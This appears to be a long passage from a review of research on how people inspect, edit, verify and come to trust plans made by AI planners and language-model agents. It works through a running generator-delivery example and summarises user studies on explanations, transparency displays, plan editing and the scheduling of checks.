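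Refutation is also a harsh test, because it treats a source the user doubts as worthless. The official may only think that the report is too old to justify a value of 0.6. Lowering the value to 0.3 would reduce the plan's chance of success to 0.81, while removing the report would reduce it to 0.76.

### Questions about plans the system didn't choose

Refutation can't explain why a plan leaves out something the user wanted, because the answer depends on all possible plans. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a web tool that explains such omissions by showing which goals conflict.

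The user lists the properties they want the plan to have and marks some as requirements. The planner finds a plan that meets the requirements, and the user can then ask why the plan lacks one of the other properties. The tool answers using minimal unsolvable goal subsets. Each is a set of goals that no plan can meet together, but removing any one goal makes the rest achievable.

Suppose the official wants three things from the generator plan:

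- The generator arrives by Tuesday night.
- The truck stays off the bridge.
- The truck is back by Wednesday for a vaccine delivery.

Going by road on Tuesday meets the first and third goals but uses the bridge. Taking Tuesday's ferry meets the first two, but the ferry doesn't return until Thursday, too late for the vaccine delivery. Delivering the vaccines first and then taking a later ferry meets the last two, but the generator arrives late. If there are no other options, the three goals form a minimal unsolvable subset. When the official asks why the plan uses the bridge, the tool can show that avoiding it means either a late generator or a missed vaccine delivery. The official might then decide to hire a second truck.

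Eifler and Hoffmann's example has two trucks with limited fuel, five packages and eleven properties. If the user asks why the red truck doesn't avoid a certain road, the tool answers that two of the packages would then have to travel in different trucks.

Finding all the conflicts takes far more computation than refutation. With one delivery fixed as a requirement, the other ten properties can form 1,024 combinations, and the planner has to establish which are impossible. For user studies, the tool therefore computes the conflicts in advance. The answers also depend on how accurate the planning model is. If the model omits the second truck, the planner will report a conflict that the official could easily resolve.

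The user study had only six participants, all planning researchers from one university group. They tried to find the plan with the most points, where each property was worth one to three points. Only three could ask questions, and all three reached 9 points, in an average of 6.3 attempts. Of the other three, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten attempts. The questions may have saved effort, but scores hardly differed among the people who finished.

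Almost all participants started by choosing requirements that no plan could meet, and the version they used couldn't yet explain why. The experimenters also assigned the points used for scoring in this study, so the score can't show whether the answers help people who are still working out what they want. Eifler and Hoffmann planned a larger study with people outside planning research.

### Showing the alternatives afterwards

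A language model agent usually has no formal model that a program could search for conflicts, but it can try several approaches and show the user how the results differ. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose waiting until an agent has finished and then showing the paths it didn't take, so that it doesn't have to interrupt the user about every assumption. In their example, a teacher's agent finds a price for aquarium tickets that is correct for state residents, but some of the pupils live out of state.

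In their experiment, 48 people with some knowledge of statistics stated a belief about a research question, read one or more AI analyses, and then stated their belief again. In one condition, they saw a single analysis with the most extreme result available. In the other, they saw three or nine analyses, along with the choices that led to each.

People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight, by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41) on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it completely. They also spent about 138 seconds longer reading and found the task more demanding. Seeing nine analyses had little advantage over seeing three.

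Because the single result was always extreme, the experiment shows that alternatives protect people from an outlier. Alternatives would probably matter less when the agent's result is typical. More generally, people rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants what they would try next, only six suggested a specific change to the analysis.

Showing alternatives after the agent finishes works well when the user can still discard the result, such as an analysis or a price quote. In the generator purchase, the official needs to see the alternatives before the agent pays the supplier.

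### Checking a plan against the user's rules

A user who already knows what a plan must never do can leave some of the checking to a program. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with a model checker, a program that goes through every state a system can reach and tests whether the system obeys given rules.

1. The user describes the task, and GPT-4 writes a plan.
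2. GPT-4 also extracts rules from the description, translates them into formal logic, and translates them back into plain language.
3. The user ticks the rules that are correct and sets a slider for how strictly each should apply.
4. The model checker tests the plan and lists the rules it breaks.
5. GPT-4 tries again with that list, up to three attempts in total.

Suppose the official writes that the truck must not cross the bridge until someone has confirmed its weight limit. In the logic that VeriPlan uses, this becomes

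(¬ *cross*) **U** *confirmed*,

where ¬ means "not" and **U** means "until". But in this logic, "until" also requires the second event to happen. A plan that takes the ferry and never asks about the bridge would break the rule, although the official would have no objection to it. The plain-language version might still read "don't cross until confirmed", so the official could easily tick it without noticing the problem.

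GPT-4 also translates the plan for the model checker, and the user doesn't review that translation. A successful check therefore shows that the translated plan obeys the translated rules, but not that the bridge is open or that the supplier has a generator.

VeriPlan is less likely to test a rule when its slider is set low, so a plan can pass because the program skipped the rule. Four of the twelve people in the user study said they didn't understand what the slider percentages did. One participant, planning how to move people through a hospital, set a safety rule about escorts to 70% to leave room for negotiation.

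Participants rated the full system as more useful than versions without the sliders, without the rule translation, or without any checking, and they rated its output higher than the output of the last two. When they couldn't correct the translated rules, five participants stopped after one or two attempts because they could see that the rules were wrong. This suggests that people want to confirm the rules before relying on the check. But Lee and colleagues measured only ratings, so the study doesn't show whether the final plans were correct more often.

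*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) applies automatic checks to work that several agents share. The user first approves a hierarchy of goals. As the agents work, a program tests each goal, flags conflicts such as a flight that lands after a show starts, and suggests repairs. It pauses only the affected branches, so a problem with a ferry wouldn't stop another agent from ordering fuel.

OrchVis reports whether each goal has been met, along with a satisfaction score:

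*S* = (hard constraints met / all hard constraints) + *λ* × (soft constraints met / all soft constraints).

The score could mislead a user who looked only at it. If *λ* is above 0.25, a plan that breaks one of four hard constraints but meets every soft one scores higher than a plan that meets every hard constraint but no soft ones. The paper has no user study, so it is unclear which of the two indicators people would use.

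### Editing the graph

A user can change the plan on the screen instead of asking for a new one. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBIPOM, a system that draws the plan as a graph of steps for agents that specialise in mathematics, code, search and common sense. The user can revise the graph in several ways.

| Method | What the user does | What happens to the plan |
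| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-plan feedback | Writes a comment | The language model rewrites the whole plan |
| Targeted feedback | Selects some steps and writes a comment | The model rewrites only those steps |
| Direct editing | Adds, deletes, changes or reconnects steps | The program makes exactly that change |
| Assisted merging or splitting | Selects the steps to combine or the step to divide | The model works out the details |

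Targeted feedback can leave the model without relevant context, though it seems safer because the rest of the plan stays the same. To keep the model focused, AMBIPOM gives it only the selected steps and their inputs and outputs. If the official selects the ferry delivery and asks for a way to load the generator, the model has no information about whether an earlier step already provides a crane.

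The researchers tested how much this matters by damaging working plans, asking a model to repair them, and running the results. These are the shares of repaired mathematics plans that gave the right answer:

| Repair needed | Whole-plan feedback | Targeted feedback | Targeted, with the full plan visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Correct a step's description | 86% | 90% | 88% |
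| Assign a different agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Targeted feedback worked well for correcting a single description but badly for adding a step. Giving the model the whole plan helped it add steps and merge parallel ones, though it still did much worse than when it rewrote everything. With whole-plan feedback, an average of at least 97% of the steps outside the intended repair stayed the same.

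In the user study, 13 people from an industrial research lab revised plans that could contain errors and then used them to answer questions. Each person worked with both the full system and a basic version that had only whole-plan feedback and simple direct edits. They produced slightly better plans with the basic version. But the full system's assisted merging and splitting took less mental effort than doing so by hand, and its targeted feedback reduced the number of messages.

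Participants compared whole-plan feedback to "rolling a dice", although it was the most reliable method in the repair test. Their caution may still have been sensible, because the comments in the test named the exact step and repair. A vaguer comment, such as "make the delivery safer", gives the model much more freedom to change the plan.

Ten of the 13 participants reviewed the plan before running it, and the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Over the session, participants trusted the assisted edits more and checked less. By the end, some accepted intermediate results because they looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this to fatigue.

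*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user take over steps as well as edit them. The plan sits in a shared document, and each step is assigned to either the user or the agent. The user can correct the agent's output for one step before the next step uses it. In the generator plan, the official could take the step "phone the ministry about the bridge" and leave the bookings to the agent. Sixteen researchers who tried Cocoa found it easier to steer than a chat interface with the same agent, and no harder to use. Easier steering is useful, but this finding doesn't establish that people steer the agent away from errors.

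### When editing helps and when it does harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that measured the effect of editing a plan separately from the effect of supervising its execution. The researchers assigned 248 people to four groups. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could supervise the agent as it carried them out, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks.

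People who could edit the plan were able to add, delete, reword or split steps. People who supervised its execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. They could also ask for another attempt after seeing the result. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered all the requirements and details.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan | Quality after editing | Correct: neither | Correct: supervision only | Correct: editing only | Correct: both |
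| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

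Editing clearly helped only with the currency exchange task. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. A user could fix this by clicking "split step". The tutorial explained the one-action limit, but few people got the task right.

Editing made all three perfect plans worse on average. This is partly unavoidable, because a plan that already scores 5 can't improve. But the damage also affected results on the alarm task, where the success rate was significantly lower in the groups that could edit.

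People used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have deleted lines that looked redundant but contained information the agent needed, though He and colleagues don't report which kinds of edit were harmful.

Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was right, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and supervisors could reject it. Reviewing the plan more carefully couldn't have caught this problem, because it wasn't visible in the plan. Across all the tasks, about a third of the perfect plans still led to wrong results, mostly because the agent used a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action.

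The extra involvement increased people's workload, and those who edited plans or supervised execution were less confident in the part they had worked on. Overall, the group that did both got 56% of the tasks right, compared with 54% for the group that did neither.

### Why trust did not become better calibrated

He et al. expected editing to make people more critical. They asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted any other plan. About half of the answers were calibrated in every group.

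The problem is clearest in the two groups that couldn't edit, because everyone in them saw the same plans. The reported rates imply that these people trusted flawed plans as often as perfect ones (87% of each).

A weakness of this measure is that a plan's quality didn't always match how well it worked. The credit card plan had a flaw but worked 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable, while the plan for Japan was perfect but almost always failed. Judging people's trust by the outcome instead gives the same answer, though. In the group with neither kind of involvement, trust averaged 87% both on the three tasks where the agent usually succeeded and on the three where it usually failed.

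The most likely reason is that the flawed plans looked good. They had clear steps and covered most of the request, and one participant wrote that the plans "look nice". Editing didn't reveal the flaws, because the screen didn't show what action the agent would take for each step. People also couldn't return to the plan once execution started. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, so users can immediately see the effect of an edit.

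Seeing the results helped with one task. In the group with neither kind of involvement, 89% trusted the currency plan beforehand, but only 52% trusted the result, which was always missing a transaction. For the trip to Japan, more than 60% of the people in that group who got a wrong itinerary still trusted it. A missing transaction is probably easier to notice than one broken condition among a dozen in an itinerary.

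The agent used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. A current model would probably produce far fewer invalid actions. But the effect of editing could be worse, because more of the plans would already be good and people could only make those worse. The more recent AMBIPOM study similarly found that extra editing tools didn't improve the plans and that people checked less as they went on, but it was much smaller and didn't compare trust in good and bad plans.

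### When to ask the user to check

Supervising every action is tiring, and checking only at the end can mean redoing a lot of work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates where to put checks so that the whole task takes the least time.

The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually checked the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first error, then told the agent how to fix it. The agent then redid everything from that step onwards.

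The model needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent gets a step right
- *c*, the time the user needs for a check
- *d*, the time needed to inspect one step when looking for an error
- *r*, the time the agent needs to redo one step

It leaves out the time for explaining the correction, because the user has to do that whenever the check happens. In a simplified version where the corrected steps always succeed, a stretch of *L* steps with one check at the end adds an expected

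*c* + Σ *p*^(*m*−1) × (1 − *p*) × [*m* × *d* + (*L* − *m* + 1) × *r*],

where the sum runs over every step *m* that could contain the first error. The user inspects *m* steps to find it, and the agent redoes that step and all the later ones in the stretch.

Suppose an agent has eight steps to complete, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing one takes 20. The expected extra time is:

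| When the user checks | Steps 90% reliable | Steps 99% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After every step | 98 seconds | 82 seconds |
| After every two steps | 67 seconds | 43 seconds |
| After every four steps | 61 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Only at the end | 74 seconds | 18 seconds |

Two checks are best at 90% reliability, but at 99% a single check at the end is best because the agent rarely has anything to redo. Zhou and colleagues found the same in a simulation of a 16-step task. Their full model also allows for repeated errors and for steps that differ in reliability or duration, and it places more checks around the steps most likely to fail.

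Forty-eight people tested the schedule by supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. People took 229 seconds per task with the scheduled checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer when the error came late. The scheduled checks were preferred by 81% of participants.

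This probably overstates the saving in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. With the reliabilities the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. The share of error-free runs will grow as agents improve.

Time is also the wrong measure for some steps. An agent that is 99% reliable would save time by asking only at the end, but by then it might have bought the wrong generator. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for money and risk as well as time, and require a check before certain high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. The generator plan would then include a check before the purchase, since the supplier may not take the generator back.

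The model also assumes that the user recognises an error whenever the agent asks. People checking a web agent's finished work accepted many wrong results, and in Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Missing an error can be worse at an early check than at the end, because the model treats everything before a successful check as correct. If the official approves the wrong bridge report at the first check, a later search for the problem will start after that check.

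## Experiments in which people judge or use a whole plan

In some experiments, pilots, vehicle operators and ordinary users judged a complete plan. Showing them the planner's reasons usually helped them use its good plans, while showing its uncertainty had mixed effects. Seeing a plan may also change how people think about the problem before they start to judge the plan.

### A poor route between two storms

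Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights that had run into bad weather and asked them to decide what each aircraft should do. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. A map showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and the program calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots used each version of the program:

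- **Sketching:** pilots drew their own routes point by point.
- **On request:** pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer would find the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case opened.

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer automatically suggested a poor route. It treated the forecast as certain, so it chose a route with no forecast turbulence or rain, even though this route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown and merged. A western route with some light turbulence was better.

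| Pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explored more than one general direction in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Four of the ten pilots using the automatic design chose a poor plan, but so did one of the ten sketching pilots, who chose the same route without any suggestion. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten. Layton and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the automatic design induced 40% of its pilots to choose the poor plan.

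Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored an alternative to the suggested eastern route, so they weren't accepting the suggestion blindly. Several tried the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third, rejected it for that reason alone, and returned to the eastern route by default. They showed no sign of considering how the storms beside the eastern route might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation.

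The same could happen with the generator plan. An official who sees the road route first might look at the ferry, dislike the long wait for the next sailing, and go back to the road without asking about the bridge.

Stronger statistical evidence comes from a flight out of Portland. Nine of ten pilots in each computer-assisted group chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to a forecast storm. Only two of the ten sketching pilots chose it, and six stayed farther away. Both routes were reasonable, but the sketching pilots had thought more about the forecast. They had to zoom in to draw the next leg, and this showed them how close the direct path came to the storm. Several then considered what would happen if the storm moved.

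Sketching also led some pilots to choose less efficient routes. On another flight, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route that used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, partly because some hadn't looked at the winds. Nobody in the automatic group chose that route. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

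Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report results for 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. They conclude that a suggestion early in a person's work on a problem affects how they assess the situation and compare solutions. But the pilot data provide little evidence about timing itself, because the on-request and automatic versions differ mainly in when the suggestion appears, and three pilots chose the poor route with one version and four with the other.

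Layton and colleagues propose that the computer should offer the best route in each general direction, so that the user has to compare them. They also warn that users might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), by researchers working on military robots, presents a three-level model of what a display should show about an agent and its plan. The levels are based on a theory that people follow a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

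| Level | What the display shows | In the generator plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent's goal, current state and proposed action | "Take the generator by road" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "The road is quicker, and the bridge can carry the truck" |
| 3 | Predicted results, with their likelihood and uncertainty | "It should arrive by noon, but the bridge report may be out of date" |

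Dependencies mostly belong to level 2 and confidence values to level 3. Level 3 also includes predictions, so an experiment that adds the whole level at once can't separate their effect from that of uncertainty. A display doesn't always need every level, since someone with little time might only need the proposed action and its likely result.

The model also includes a separate outcome that verification accuracy doesn't measure, in which a person correctly rejects the agent's plan but replaces it with another bad one. For example, an official might correctly reject the road because the bridge is closed, then book a ferry that can't carry the generator's weight. This would count as a success in an experiment where people only accept or reject a plan. Layton and colleagues could observe such mistakes because their pilots had to choose a route.

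Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less.

### Choosing plans for several unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people directing a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a main plan and a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays, and the agent's main plan was the wrong choice in three of each eight.

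Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviews this trial and describes what each display added:

| Display | What it added | Right recommendations that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | The plan alone | About 76% |
| Reasons | How speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities affected the choice | 87% |
| Reasons and uncertainty | Doubts, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed | 89% |

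Each person saw five correct recommendations per display. Showing the reasons therefore led to about one more correct acceptance for every two people, and showing the uncertainty led to about one more for every ten. The difference between the last two displays was not significant.

These figures exclude wrong recommendations, where a warning should be most useful. Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance increased with the level of transparency. Showing uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted correct plans, so any benefit probably came from helping them reject wrong ones. The fuller displays didn't increase workload or response time.

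Participants could catch the agent's mistakes by comparing its reasons with messages they had just read. Those messages contained outside information that the agent did not account for, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intentions. In the generator plan, an official who had heard that morning that the bridge was closed could similarly spot the problem with the reason "the bridge can carry the truck." Stating the reason would help much less if neither the agent nor the official knew about the closure.

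Trust also rose, though according to Bhaskara only when the display included uncertainty. People may find an agent more credible when it shows its uncertainty. But the agent was wrong equally often with every display, so the higher trust isn't an improvement in itself.

### What adding uncertainty changed

In a 2016 trial by Stowers and colleagues, people managed a team of vehicles defending a base. The trial separated the parts of level 3 by using three displays. The first showed the plan and the agent's reasons, the second added predictions, and the third added what the agent was uncertain about and what it had assumed as a result. For example, the agent was uncertain how long a search would take and assumed it would be quick. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same base-defence task.

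People accepted the most correct recommendations with the third display and the fewest with the first, but Bhaskara notes that the trial's report gives no statistics for this difference. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) also reports that performance rose with the more transparent displays, but usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues warn that showing uncertainty may also reduce trust.

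Bhaskara also describes a trial by Selkowitz and colleagues, in which people monitored a simulated robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. They understood the situation better when the display gave the robot's reasons and predictions, but this benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further.

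| Trial | Effect of uncertainty on performance or understanding | Effect on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercado and colleagues | No significant change in correct acceptance | Increased |
| Stowers and colleagues | Possible improvement | Possible decrease |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Earlier benefit disappeared | No further increase |

Differences between the displays may explain some of the disagreement. Mercado and colleagues used faded icons with short written statements, Selkowitz and colleagues used semi-opaque blocks, and Stowers and colleagues wrote out each doubt with the matching assumption. People can check a written assumption, while a faded icon may only show them that something is doubtful.

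All three trials also added uncertainty last, to a screen that already showed the plan and the reasons, so any harm might come from the uncertainty or from having more to read. To separate the two, researchers would need one display that showed uncertainty without the reasons and another that added the same amount of unrelated text.

A convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, also in Bhaskara's review, suggests that even a small addition can confuse people. An agent recommended changing the route because of dense fog, and one display added that the report was an hour old. Wright and colleagues thought this created ambiguity, perhaps because people couldn't tell whether an hour was too long. Bhaskara lists the experiment among those where extra information made performance worse, although the share of correct acceptances and rejections did not differ between the two displays. A plan display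 that gives the date of the bridge report should probably also state how often the ministry inspects the bridge.

Across the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, showing people an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but showing them more than that had inconsistent effects. Workload and response time mostly stayed the same. The evidence base is small, and Jessie Chen, who led the work on the transparency model, co-wrote at least four of the five studies.

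The benefit may also depend on how much the automation does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on plant control. Transparency helped people in the two experiments where automation worked at the level of single components. The benefit did not appear in the third, where the automation had its own displays and carried out whole procedures, which is much closer to what a language model agent does with a plan.

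### Trust in language model planners

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a classical planner with GPT-4o on a simple problem in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Thirty people judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for correct verdicts. The classical planner was always right, and the language model planners were right half the time.

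| Planner | Correct verdicts | Trust afterwards, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical planner | 88% | 6.27 |
| Language model | 76% | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 88% | No significant difference from the plain language model |
| Language model with a revised plan | 69% | 4.45 |

The 12-point gain with explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it doesn't show that explanations help people check plans. Participants judged the plain language model's plan before learning whether it was right, but in the explanation condition they first read an explanation that stated whether the plan was right. It might state, for example, that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. Anyone who believed the explanation would have scored 100%.

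The explanations were also accurate, because the researchers had written them by hand. A language model's own explanation could defend a wrong plan.

In the revision condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the model rewrote everything from there, though the new plan could still be wrong. Trust was 0.6 points higher than with the plain language model and accuracy was seven percentage points lower, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan must be better. This is plausible and would fit He and colleagues' much larger plan-editing experiment, in which people trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones. But thirty people judging two plans each are too few to establish it.

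All of the classical planner's plans were correct, so the only possible error was to reject one, which people did in 12% of their verdicts. Someone who accepted every plan would score 100% with the classical planner and 50% with the language model, so the higher accuracy that the researchers expected with a more reliable planner would not necessarily mean that people judged the plans better.

### Plans people prefer and plans that help

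Balepur and colleagues studied whether a plan helps the person who carries it out. Their 126 participants worked on 300 multi-step mathematics and trivia questions. A language model wrote two plans for each question.

1. The participant saw both plans and chose the one that seemed more helpful, or marked a tie.
2. The program assigned one of the two plans at random, whatever the participant had chosen.
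3. The participant followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for mathematics or a search engine for trivia, and had three minutes to answer.

Some people are better at trivia than others, so comparing average scores could confuse a good plan with a skilled user. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that a person answers correctly is

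P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *θ* is the person's skill, *β* is the difficulty of the question when using that plan, and *γ* is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation covers the time taken. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower *β* is the more helpful.

The researchers then checked how often different judges picked the more helpful plan:

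| Judge | Mathematics | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most users' preference | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 59% | 56% |
| The plan that worked better for a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

These percentages probably understate how good the judges were. The study recorded 4,388 attempts, only about seven per plan, so its estimate of which plan was more helpful must sometimes be wrong. This would pull every judge's score towards 50%.

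Another result avoids this problem. Because the program assigned plans at random, Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they had preferred with people who got the other one. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast. People therefore weren't preferring the plans that suited them individually, either.

Users tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. These features said little about which plan helped. In 129 cases, most users preferred the less helpful plan, often for understandable reasons:

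- One plan had users look up, in a single search, the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. The search failed for one user and led to an irrelevant page. The less popular plan split the question into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded.
- Another question was how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most users preferred to work with season totals and divide at the end, a familiar method that led to the right answer 30% of the time. Working per game from the start succeeded every time.

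Both basketball plans are logically correct, and a dependency graph would show nothing wrong with either. The popular one requires larger sums, which create more chances for error. When the researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most of the failures also came from carrying out a valid step badly.

Choosing between two plans in this study was harder than the usual decision about whether to accept one. The researchers had checked the plans' quality by hand, so users were mostly comparing two usable plans, and people may be much better at telling a sound plan from an unsound one. The plans were also plain text that didn't show dependencies, sources or confidence values, so the study didn't test whether showing them would have helped.

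### From short, fixed plans to open-ended ones

Most of these experiments used plans that researchers could score. An expert can rate a route between two thunderstorms as poor, and a trivia question has a correct answer. Many of the plans people request from language models are harder to score. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term goals, including health and career goals. ChatGPT helped them break large goals into steps, but its advice was often generic or idealised, and they had to adapt it to their circumstances.

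Some of their uncertainty came from the task, such as where to begin and whether the goal was feasible, and some came from the AI, such as whether its advice was credible and suited their situation. Nobody could check a confidence value for a plan to change careers until long afterwards, and by then the person would probably have changed the plan.

The vehicle operators chose between two fixed options, but a web agent can revise its plan whenever a page fails to load. Its display therefore also has to show which reasons and confidence values have changed since the user approved the plan.

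If pilots with thousands of hours of experience can drift back to a poor suggestion, less experienced people probably can too. The benefit of seeing reasons is less likely to carry over to them, because it depends on knowing something the agent doesn't. A logistics officer can evaluate a reason such as "the bridge can carry the truck", but someone planning their first field hospital may only be able to tell that it sounds sensible. The participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment were in a similar position when they weighed the AI's arguments.

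The vehicle agent was wrong on three missions in eight and the gripper planner on half of its plans, so people in these trials had good reason to stay alert. With a planner that is wrong once in fifty times, users would get little practice at rejecting plans, and their correct rejection rate could be much lower, even with the same display.
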